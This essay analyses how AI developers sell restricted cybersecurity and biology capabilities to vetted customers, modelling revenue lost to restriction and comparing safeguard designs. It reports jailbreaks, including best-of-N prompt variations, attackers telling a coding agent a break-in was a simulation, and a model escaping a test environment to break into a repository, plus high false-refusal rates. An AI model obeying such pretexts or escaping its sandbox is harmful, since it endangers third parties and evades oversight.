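# Selling Restricted AI Capabilities to Vetted Customers: Revenue, Leaks and Whether Restraint Lasts

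## What trusted access is and how it came to AI

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer offers some of a model's abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted it for their models' strongest cybersecurity skills, and Anthropic also applies it to biology. OpenAI and Anthropic sell this access, so their programmes are a line of business as well as a safety measure.

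OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. A security tester asks GPT‑5.5, then the company's newest general model, for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The flaw is in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. It was already listed in the CVE list, the shared catalogue of known software flaws, and React's developers had posted a warning about it in December 2025. The tester wants to use the exploit to confirm that a repair works, on systems they have permission to test.

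The ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 does not write the exploit. The tester gets either a notice that the chat raised a possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to apply to the programme, or an offer of safer help, such as a script that checks which version of the software is running. Once OpenAI vets and approves the tester, the same model under looser safeguards writes the exploit, builds a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on and documents the steps.

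The tester then asks for something riskier: running the exploit against a live internet address. The approved version declines and suggests ways to check the tester's own systems without breaking in. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI gives to a smaller group after stronger verification, writes a tool that probes the address, tries the exploit and records what comes back from any machine it breaks into. OpenAI picked these examples, which illustrate how it means the programme to work but don't measure how often it works that way.

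### Why the developer has to judge the person

The tester's last request doesn't show who owns the address, and a consultant with a signed contract would type the same words as an attacker. Milder requests are ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a responsible repair or a break-in.

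Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls all of cybersecurity dual use, since whatever helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. For example, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Anthropic reported the flaw, which has since been patched, but an attacker who found it first could have crashed any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it.

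A developer can't rely on what people say they are doing, because people lie. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions hackers who, in August 2026, told the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, that a break-in was a simulation and used the agent to attack seven companies. An attacker can write a legitimate purpose as easily as a defender can. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation about who the customer is, whom they work for and what they have done with their account so far. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI makes this the principle of its programme and describes risk as depending partly on the model and partly on the user, the signs that they can be trusted and their level of access.

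Providers still need to check the text after they have checked the person. A real security consultant can attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over a real consultant's account. OpenAI's May programme let approved customers do more with its models, but still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing.

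### Classifiers, tiers and tokens

Classifiers do much of the blocking. These are separate automated checks that scan requests or answers and stop those they flag as dangerous. The classifiers on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A restricted capability is one that the developer has but denies to the general public in this way. The public version of a model is the one everyone can buy, and the restricted version is the more permissive one for vetted customers. Claude Mythos is the restricted version of Fable.

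Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models stop "most cyber work", which must include a great deal that is harmless. Both companies concede that they produce false blocks, meaning refusals or blocks that stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Broad blocks also make approval valuable, because a company whose security team can do its job with the public version has little reason to apply for the restricted one. A stricter classifier therefore drives away some lawful business but also creates demand for the restricted version.

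Most programmes divide trusted access into tiers, each with its own permitted uses, entry requirements and monitoring. In the May example, the tester began with no special access, moved up to a tier for everyday defensive work and ended in a tier for authorised attacks. OpenAI has since renamed the arrangement, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models it has trained specially for cybersecurity.

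Developers mostly sell this access by the token, a small chunk of text. They charge one price per million tokens the model reads and a higher price per million it writes. Mediasat reports prices of $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those rates, a customer pays $80 for the model to read 10 million tokens of code and $20 for it to write half a million tokens of findings. Mythos 5.2 has the same list price, so any extra revenue from approving a customer has to come from extra use.

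### From a proposal to a product

The idea of trusted access came before the products. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* appeared in 2022. In 2025, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed differential access for cyber defenders in *Asymmetry by Design*. The same year, Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposed access controls that depend on verifying the user.

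What turned proposals into programmes was probably the speed at which the models improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT‑5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max scored 76% that November. These are the company's own measurements, and exercises are easier than real targets, but OpenAI said it was planning for the trend to continue. It opened its programme eight weeks later. The main dates since then are these:

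- 5 February 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, with an invitation-only route to more permissive models and $10 million in usage credits for defenders.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company says it has no plans to release the model generally.
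- 14 April: OpenAI adds tiers and offers the highest of them GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. It aims to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber follows in a limited preview on 7 May.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, as it announces in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduces the first public and restricted pair. Three days later the company suspends both. They return by 1 July with a new classifier, after an episode of US export controls that Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, traces to a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.
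- 10 August: OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.6‑Cyber for vetted defenders and expands Daybreak, Axios reports.
- 2 September: Google opens its own limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners, which Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls the Fairwind Program. By 1 October Google is also promising those defenders its top model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).
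- 6 October: Anthropic reorganises its cyber access into three tiers and opens them to applications. Glasswing members move into one of them, Specialized Access.
- 5 November: OpenAI releases GPT‑6 Cyber to a small group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks. It is the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year by the count of Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.
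- 9 November: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) updates the pair. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a cybersecurity programme or a life-sciences one.
- 17 November: Reflection AI puts its hacking agent, Laser, behind a vetted-access programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules* (2026) passes this on from Axios.

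Reflection AI differs from the other companies because its business is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. If even such a company wants to vet the users of a hacking tool, the practice has spread well beyond the firms that started it.

OpenAI and Anthropic started with different views on who should choose the customers. Anthropic picked its first partners by name. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it would rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks, though it still gave its most permissive models to a small selected group. By October Anthropic was also taking applications. People outside the labs had pressed for more open access rules. In a May paper, Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, an American cable and broadband company,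 and her colleagues warned that whole segments of critical infrastructure may go unprotected when labs grant access case by case. In a September paper, she called for published eligibility rules and for criteria from NIST, the US standards agency, for judging a model's cyber skills, so that operators don't have to rely on vendors' claims. Broadband Breakfast, which covered both papers, also reports that Comcast has run Mythos across 258 of its own systems. Comcast therefore has an interest in keeping its access, but that doesn't weaken the point about vendors' claims.

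The product has also changed. OpenAI said in May that GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5, only to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI says GPT‑6 Cyber outperforms its general model, GPT‑6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, and Shao reports that the company trains its cyber models both to refuse less and to be better at the work. Customers approved for the latest model therefore also get skill that the public version lacks, and a thief who obtained it would gain more than from the early models.

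### Will it last, and how does it get out?

It remains unclear whether selling to vetted customers makes restriction cheap enough to last. When a model wrongly blocks lawful work, the customer may take that work to a rival. A developer can afford to keep restricting if sales to vetted customers recover most of the lost revenue. Otherwise, each new competitor gives it a reason to loosen the public version. OpenAI clearly has a commercial interest in this market. Shao describes security as an important part of the company's plan for selling to businesses, and notes that it has hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The pace of releases also gives some reason to doubt that restriction will last. In April Anthropic held that no existing safeguards were good enough for general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for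 general use* (2026) reports that a public model of the same class followed in less than three months. Anthropic kept the cyber and biology blocks on that model, so it had not abandoned restriction, but it was holding back much less than before.

A leak here means any route by which a restricted capability or its equivalent reaches someone the programme meant to exclude. An approved customer may misuse the model or lose control of an account. A competitor may train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or reach the same level independently and release the result to everybody. OpenAI wrote in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would spread before long. Both companies describe the restriction as a way to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers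 have the same tools.

A developer that wants more revenue from trusted access has to approve more customers, and each approved customer is another place the capability can leak from.

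## Counting what a restriction costs and what selling to vetted customers recovers

The account starts from a comparison with something that didn't happen: the same model, at the same price, sold to every lawful customer with no cyber or biology blocks. The revenue the developer loses by restricting, F, is the difference between what that model would have earned and what the public version earns. It has two parts:

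F = D + S

D is legitimate demand for the restricted capability, meaning what security testers, vaccine researchers and other lawful users would spend on work that the public version is designed to refuse, such as writing an exploit for a security test. S is revenue lost on work that the developer is happy to permit, such as a harmless bug fix that triggers the cyber classifier.

False blocks are the obvious source of S, but their cost is hard to estimate from block rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* put the share of blocked sessions at under 5% in June. That figure doesn't measure lost revenue, because one block can end a job that would have run for hours, and it leaves out people who never open a session because they expect a refusal.

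Conditions of access also add to S, and they can shut out customers whose requests would never be blocked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it kept every prompt and answer for 30 days to look for misuse. That ruled out zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model because storing their confidential data would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Microsoft restricted its internal use. Anthropic did not impose the condition on the latest version of Opus, its cheaper line of models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A bank that turned down Fable could still buy Opus, so S includes only the difference between what it would have spent on Fable and what it spent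 on Opus.

The remaining part of S is delay. Nine weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its first public model of the same class. That is a long time in this business, where more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers kept buying older models during the wait, so the loss is again the difference between what they would have spent with the new model available and what they actually spent.

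Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put off training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, and that it warned investors such pauses could delay revenue. But a developer that sold its model to everyone would still want to stop thieves from copying it, so only the part of the delay that the restriction caused goes into S.

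Weak sales call for the same caution, because blocks and retention may not explain the whole shortfall. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools, according to data the payments firm Ramp collected from 70,000 companies. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, citing a Financial Times report, says that analysts and investors mainly blamed the high price and older models' ability to do most everyday work, problems that a model without blocks would also have had.

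### What vetted sales win back

Trusted access recovers some of D. The developer approves some of the demand, and approved customers then get some of their work done:

R = a × u × D + P

Here a is the share of D that the developer approves, and u is the share of approved use that the developer's remaining safeguards don't block. The tester in OpenAI's May example had approval, but the model still refused to run the exploit against a live address. If the tester had permission to attack that address, the refusal lowered u.

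We should measure *a* in money rather than number of customers. OpenAI set out to reach thousands of individual defenders, but a thousand volunteers who each spend a few dollars raise *a* by less than one large bank does. A developer can therefore admit many customers and still recover little revenue.

P is revenue from constrained products, whose users can't direct the restricted model or see its raw output. One example is a service that reads a company's code and returns only the repairs. The developer could sell this to customers it hasn't vetted or couldn't vet, so P can include revenue from demand that a leaves out. P should count only additional revenue, so if an approved bank buys the repair service and spends that much less on direct use of the model, the sale adds nothing to P.

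Running the programme costs K, which covers identity checks, reviewers, monitoring and support. The net cost of restraint and the recovery rate are then:

N = F − R + K

Recovery rate = (R − K) / F

A developer's efforts to reduce S can raise K, as happened with Anthropic's retention rule. In September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a business keep the 30 days of prompts and answers on its own servers. Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working on this alternative with customers and said it would not charge for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The hours and the free software add to K, and S falls because regulated firms can now buy Fable. The change may also reduce safety. If the automated checks find a problem, Anthropic gets an alert but can't see the data behind it, its head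 of safeguards for the two models told Bloomberg, according to Engadget.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a developer would earn 1,000 with no restriction. Legitimate demand for the restricted capability accounts for 60 of that, and false blocks, conditions and delay cost another 20. The developer approves half the demand, and its safeguards let through 80% of what approved customers try to do. Constrained products bring in 10, and the programme costs 6.

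The restriction loses 60 + 20 = 80 in revenue. Approved customers spend 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24, and constrained products add 10, so 34 is recovered. Subtracting a further cost of 6 leaves 28, which makes the recovery rate 28 / 80, or 35%, and the net cost 80 − 28 = 52.

The developer now considers two improvements. It could make its classifiers more accurate and its conditions lighter, which would cut S from 20 to 9, or it could approve 70% of the demand instead of 50%.

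| Invented case | Lost revenue F | Recovered revenue R | Net cost N | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 34 | 52 | 35% |
| S falls to 9 | 69 | 34 | 41 | 41% |
| a rises to 0.7 | 80 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 47% |

Reducing false blocks can therefore be worth as much as a large increase in approvals. To match the first improvement, the developer would have to raise approvals from 50% to about 73% of demand, which would also increase the risk of leaks.

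The table also shows a weakness in the recovery rate. More approvals produce a higher rate, 47% against 41%, but leave the developer slightly worse off, because the rate counts only money won back and barely reflects avoided losses. A company that reported a rising recovery rate could therefore still have a costlier restriction than a rival with a lower rate.

Lowering S is the cheaper option, but it is safe only if the developer's classifiers get better at telling harmless work from dangerous work. If the developer instead raises the threshold for blocking, S can fall by the same amount, but some attackers also get through.

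These sums are in revenue, but a developer cares about profit, and a lost sale also saves the cost of running the model. If serving customers takes 40% of revenue, the unrecovered 46 in the starting case reduces profit by only 27.6. Adding the programme's cost of 6 makes the net cost 33.6 instead of 52. A developer that is short of chips loses even less, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

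### When customers leave altogether

So far we have assumed that customers move only the work the developer blocks. But a large business may prefer to buy all its AI from one supplier, and if that supplier keeps refusing its security team's requests, it may move everything. Let M be the revenue lost when customers leave completely for a less restrictive rival, excluding revenue already counted in D or S.

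M can outweigh the other terms because it depends on total revenue, not just the small part that the restriction affects. In the example, trusted access recovers 28 after costs. If the developer loses 3% of its total revenue, that loss of 30 wipes out the programme's gain and raises the full cost of restraint from 52 to 82.

M also changes the value of an approval. Suppose a bank spends 10 a year, including 0.2 on restricted security work. By the formula for R, approving the bank recovers at most 0.2. But if the bank would otherwise have left, approving it saves all 10. The two improvements in the table differ by only 1.4, or 0.14% of total revenue, so a small difference in how many customers each one keeps would decide which is better. A developer that wanted to protect its revenue would approve its biggest accounts first, even if other customers needed the capability more for defence.

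Engadget reports that Anthropic named its stance on data retention as a risk to its success, particularly if other providers offered zero data retention. OpenAI announced its own version in August, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on a replacement for its rule. The timing suggests that fear of losing customers moved the company more than complaints alone had, though it had been hearing complaints all summer and may already have been working on the change.

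The revenue actually lost to a restriction is harder to measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share-sale documents, gives several possible causes for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter: Fable's retention rule, customers' dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps the season. A customer who left for a better model would have left an unrestricted Anthropic too, so that lost revenue doesn't belong in M.

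### The condition for lasting restraint

Restriction makes commercial sense for as long as

N + M < L

where L is the loss that the firm expects from unrestricted release, through liability, regulation and lost trust. This is a separate matter from whether trusted access is worth running. A developer that has already decided to restrict should sell to vetted customers whenever R is greater than K. The programme in the example easily passes that test, with 34 against 6, and the restriction may still be too expensive to keep.

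Anthropic has had to describe such losses to investors. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledges in the filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause. It has also already lost sales because of regulation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that, in an earlier copy of the prospectus, the company told investors that government actions like the export restrictions behind June's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could bring "significant reputational harm".

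Anthropic was already restricting when that episode happened, so restraint doesn't reduce the expected loss to zero, and the condition should include only the loss it avoids. To continue the invented example, suppose a serious incident would cost the developer 5,000, or five years' revenue, and restriction lowers the chance of one from 2% a year to 0.8%. The expected annual loss falls from 100 to 40. That saving of 60 is more than the net cost of 52, so the developer should keep restricting. Once 3% of revenue has gone to a rival, the net cost is 82 and the developer should stop.

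The answer depends on differences of less than a percentage point in these probabilities, and nobody can measure them that precisely. Management can therefore find a value of L that supports whichever choice it already prefers, restricting or releasing.

Competitors affect both sides of the condition. A less restrictive rival gives customers somewhere to go, which raises M, and reduces the loss a firm can avoid through its own restraint. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a rival's release makes such an incident likely anyway, a careful firm loses business through its restraint and still shares in the backlash.

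Anthropic has already used similar reasoning about a different commitment. In February it dropped a promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that itbb repeats in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Pausing development costs far more than blocking exploit writing, so the company could consistently drop that promise and keep the blocks. But the same reasoning would apply to the blocks if they became expensive enough.

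A firm can also restrict a capability at a loss because its leaders think it right. Anthropic's founders are well placed to do this because they hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains, so outside shareholders can't easily overrule them. According to thezvi, the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when it addresses investors.

Even a firm that meets the condition may restrict less than the public would want, because L includes only the developer's own losses. If attackers used its model to shut down a hospital network, much of the damage would fall on patients and hospitals, and the developer would pay only the share that courts, regulators and customers imposed on it. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so the gap between its losses and the total damage is widest for the worst disasters.

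### Why a seller might hold back quality anyway

Companies often sell a deliberately worse version of a product even when there is no danger to prevent. Economists call this versioning, and it could help explain how a developer might recover more revenue than the example suggests.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they care about quality. The seller knows how many customers of each kind there are but can't tell them apart before a sale, so it offers a range of qualities at set prices and lets customers choose. A customer who would pay a lot for the best version can always buy the ordinary one instead. The better the ordinary version is, the less the seller can charge for the best.

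In their simplest case, a customer of type θ values a product of quality q at θ × q. There are n₁ casual buyers with a low value, θ₁, and n₂ enthusiasts with a higher one, θ₂. If the seller serves both groups, it sets the quality of the ordinary version so that

C′(q₁) = θ₁ − (n₂ / n₁) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

where C′(q₁) is the cost of adding a little more quality. In a competitive market that cost would equal θ₁, what casual buyers will pay for the addition. The monopolist stops earlier. When it removes a little quality from the ordinary version, it loses almost nothing on casual buyers at first, and it can raise the price to every enthusiast. The more enthusiasts there are, the more quality it removes. If there are enough of them, it stops serving casual buyers at all.

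In this economic model, better products cost more to make. But an AI developer's two versions can be the same AI model with different safeguards, which is how Asianet Newsable describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The closer comparison is with manufacturers that damage some of their own goods so that they can charge different customers different prices, a practice described in *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996). According to *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007), Sharp did this by hiding one of the controls on a DVD player, which let it offer two sets of features while keeping the savings of mass production.

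Deneckere and McAfee point out that damaging a product can leave everyone better off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten security firms value a full product at 100 each and a stripped one at 45, while ten ordinary offices value the full product at 40 and the stripped one at 35. A seller with only the full product earns the most by charging 100 and selling only to the security firms, which brings in 1,000. If it adds the stripped version at 34 and cuts the full price to 88, the security firms still prefer the full product. Revenue rises to 1,220, the security firms save 12 each, and the offices get a product they didn't have before.

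This strategy depends on the damage hurting some customers much more than others. McAfee proves that it doesn't raise profit when every buyer values the damaged version at the same proportion of the full product's value. If the security firms had valued the stripped version at 87.5, the same proportion as the offices did, they would have bought it at 34 unless the full product cost less than 47. The seller would have taken only about 800.

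Cyber and biology blocks affect customers very unevenly. They remove most of what a penetration tester wants from a model and hardly anything that a lawyer wants. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that a developer would profit from the blocks by charging more for the full version, even if the capability were harmless. List prices don't support that suspicion so far, since Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2.

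### Where the comparison breaks down

Trusted access differs from ordinary versioning because the developer sorts customers by identity and purpose, instead of letting them sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. Mussa and Rosen show that in their market, a buyer who values quality more never ends up with lower quality than one who values it less, but trusted access has no such rule. An extortion gang might offer more for an exploit-writing model than any hospital's security team could, and the developer should refuse to sell to the gang at any price. A volunteer who maintains widely used software might get the same model with free credits.

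This limits how much pricing can raise the recovery rate. An ordinary seller that is losing buyers can cut its price or add a mid-range version. A discount doesn't help a small security firm that would pay the list price for the restricted version but can't prove who its clients are. The developer has to find better ways of checking such firms, which raises K, or sell them a constrained product, its closest equivalent to a mid-range version.

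The reason for the damage differs too. Sharp could choose which control to hide, and would presumably have left the button visible if hiding it had lost money. An AI developer that wants to prevent harm has to block whatever is dangerous, including things that many lawful customers would buy. A capability's danger doesn't make blocking it profitable, so a developer can't assume that good pricing will bring N down to zero.

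The two kinds of seller also face different losses when someone unlocks what was held back. An owner who found the hidden button on a Sharp player might have cost the company the extra profit on a better one, while someone who gets past the blocks on a public AI model might use it to break into a hospital's computer systems.

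## Splitting one model into a public and a restricted version

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a public and a restricted version of a single model. For the restricted version, Anthropic changes only the safeguards around the model. OpenAI changes the safeguards and also trains a copy of the model further on security work, so its most trusted customers get skills that the public version lacks. OpenAI's approach costs more, and under either approach the developer still has to guard against misuse of the public version.

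### Anthropic: one model, two sets of safeguards

Fable, the public version, has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic can remove them separately. In June, it gave its security partners a version without the cyber safeguards and planned to offer biologists one that keeps those but drops the biology and chemistry safeguards.

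Outside the blocked subjects, the two versions perform about equally well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A law firm therefore loses almost nothing by buying the public version.

This design is probably cheaper to build, because the developer trains one model and gets several products from it. The developer can also fix the safeguards after launch without retraining the model. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new classifier, and Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards to reduce false blocks. The continuing costs are running classifiers on every customer's traffic and keeping older models available to answer requests that Fable doesn't.

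### OpenAI: further training for the restricted version

OpenAI's public GPT‑6 Astra reviews code for security flaws and helps patch them, but won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it and checks past use for signs of abuse. In Daybreak Blue, OpenAI adjusts the safeguards on its general models for approved defenders, which is close to what Anthropic does with Mythos.

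For GPT‑6 Cyber, which it sells through Daybreak Red, OpenAI changed the model itself and not only the checks around it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of Astra trained to find software flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help develop fixes. One reason for the additional training may be that trained refusals are harder to remove than an outside classifier, which a developer can turn off for a single customer.

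The training seems to have added some skill. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target. GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for the previous restricted model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. OpenAI released the Astra and GPT‑6 Cyber scores two months apart, so the test conditions may differ, and independent verification is limited, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. If we take the scores at face value, specialised training added about 6 points, while moving from one generation of cyber model to the next added about 16.

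OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits a customer sets. When given no safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs on a variant of ExploitGym that includes a service outside the permitted area, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on CyberScoop, reports that the training included a simulation of a summer incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of an online code repository. Anthropic's design avoids this second round of training and separate safety tests for a second model. By Shao's count, OpenAI has now released four cybersecurity models in a year, each with a much smaller market than its general models.

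### What lies behind the barrier

OpenAI's design at first seems to have a large advantage, because someone who gets past Astra's safeguards doesn't reach GPT‑6 Cyber, while anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the whole of Mythos.

The advantage is small, because Astra is dangerous too. It reaches the Critical level, the highest on OpenAI's risk scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra also scored higher on ExploitGym than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had introduced for vetted customers less than a month before Astra's release. A public model can therefore be more capable of hacking than a restricted model released shortly before it, and only the safeguards keep the public from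 using that ability.

The restricted version carries the opposite risk, because a thief who takes over a Daybreak Red account also gets the extra skill. GPT‑6 Cyber's training to stay in bounds protects against the model entering someone else's system on its own, but it protects less against a thief who claims to have permission to attack that system.

Anthropic has left a different kind of capability out of the model. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the company limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says these skills stayed at roughly the level of Opus 5.5 and that related coding skills didn't suffer, Help Net Security reports. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the company had instead used a barrier with Fable 5, which gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. A jailbreak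 can't bring out a skill that the model never learned, but the developer can't sell that skill to vetted customers either. Leaving a skill out therefore suits only capabilities that the developer is willing to earn nothing from.

### One request, from classifier to answer

A gene therapy researcher might ask Fable 5.2 which changes to the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus would still allow the shell to assemble. Many gene therapies use these viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a very similar task and found that it beat models built specially for proteins. The company treats the skill as dual use because it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

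A classifier flags her request as biology, which stops Fable from responding. The system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 5, which writes the answer, and the app tells her that a different model has answered. (A flagged cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8.) If she uses the API, the interface that lets other software call the model, her request goes to the older model only if the software's developer has configured this, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Otherwise her program presumably receives a block and no answer.

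Fable 5's classifier is likely to block an ordinary question about gene therapy, even if nothing about the person asking is suspicious, because it covers most biology and chemistry. On earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. It broadened the block for Fable 5 because it was no longer sure that the narrow one was enough, given what well-resourced attackers might do with the model.

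How much a user loses when a request is blocked depends on the gap between the restricted model and the fallback. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives an example from coding. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks in a test called Program Bench. Mythos scored between 84% and 93% on them, and Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, scored between 79% and 88%. A programmer doing that kind of work would have lost about five points and might not have noticed. A penetration tester who needs a working exploit is worse off, because Opus 4.8 appears to have its own cyber safeguards and may also refuse.

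### What the block rates measure

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks came from those two subjects, these percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of them, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Biology had the smaller share even though the classifiers stopped most biology research, probably because far fewer of Fable's users are biologists.

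All of these figures are Anthropic's own. The comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 covers only the company's own apps (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork), so it leaves out businesses that build products on the API. We also can't combine the two results to get a current rate of about 2%, because the June figure counts sessions, the November one counts blocks, and Fable changed between June and the release of 5.1. Zvi suggests that each benchmark score be published with the share of tasks that hit a safeguard, which would at least show outsiders which kinds of work suffer.

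Even an accurate block rate includes blocks that cost the developer little or no revenue. Some blocks stop attackers, whose business the developer doesn't want. In other cases Opus answers instead, and a customer satisfied with its answer may spend almost as much as before.

The block rate also doesn't show which customers get blocked. Suppose 1,000 customers each run 100 sessions a month, and the classifiers block 4% of all sessions, or 4,000. If the blocks are spread evenly, each customer has four sessions blocked and probably stays. If they all fall on 40 security firms, every session those firms run is blocked, and all 40 have reason to leave. If they do, the block rate falls to zero the next month, and the developer can report a large improvement without having changed its classifiers.

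To measure how blocks affect revenue, a developer would have to track what customers spend in the months after a block and compare that with spending by similar customers who never encountered one.

### Keeping data to find what the classifiers miss

A classifier that checks requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns may also look harmless until someone compares many requests, sometimes from several accounts, which is impossible under zero data retention.

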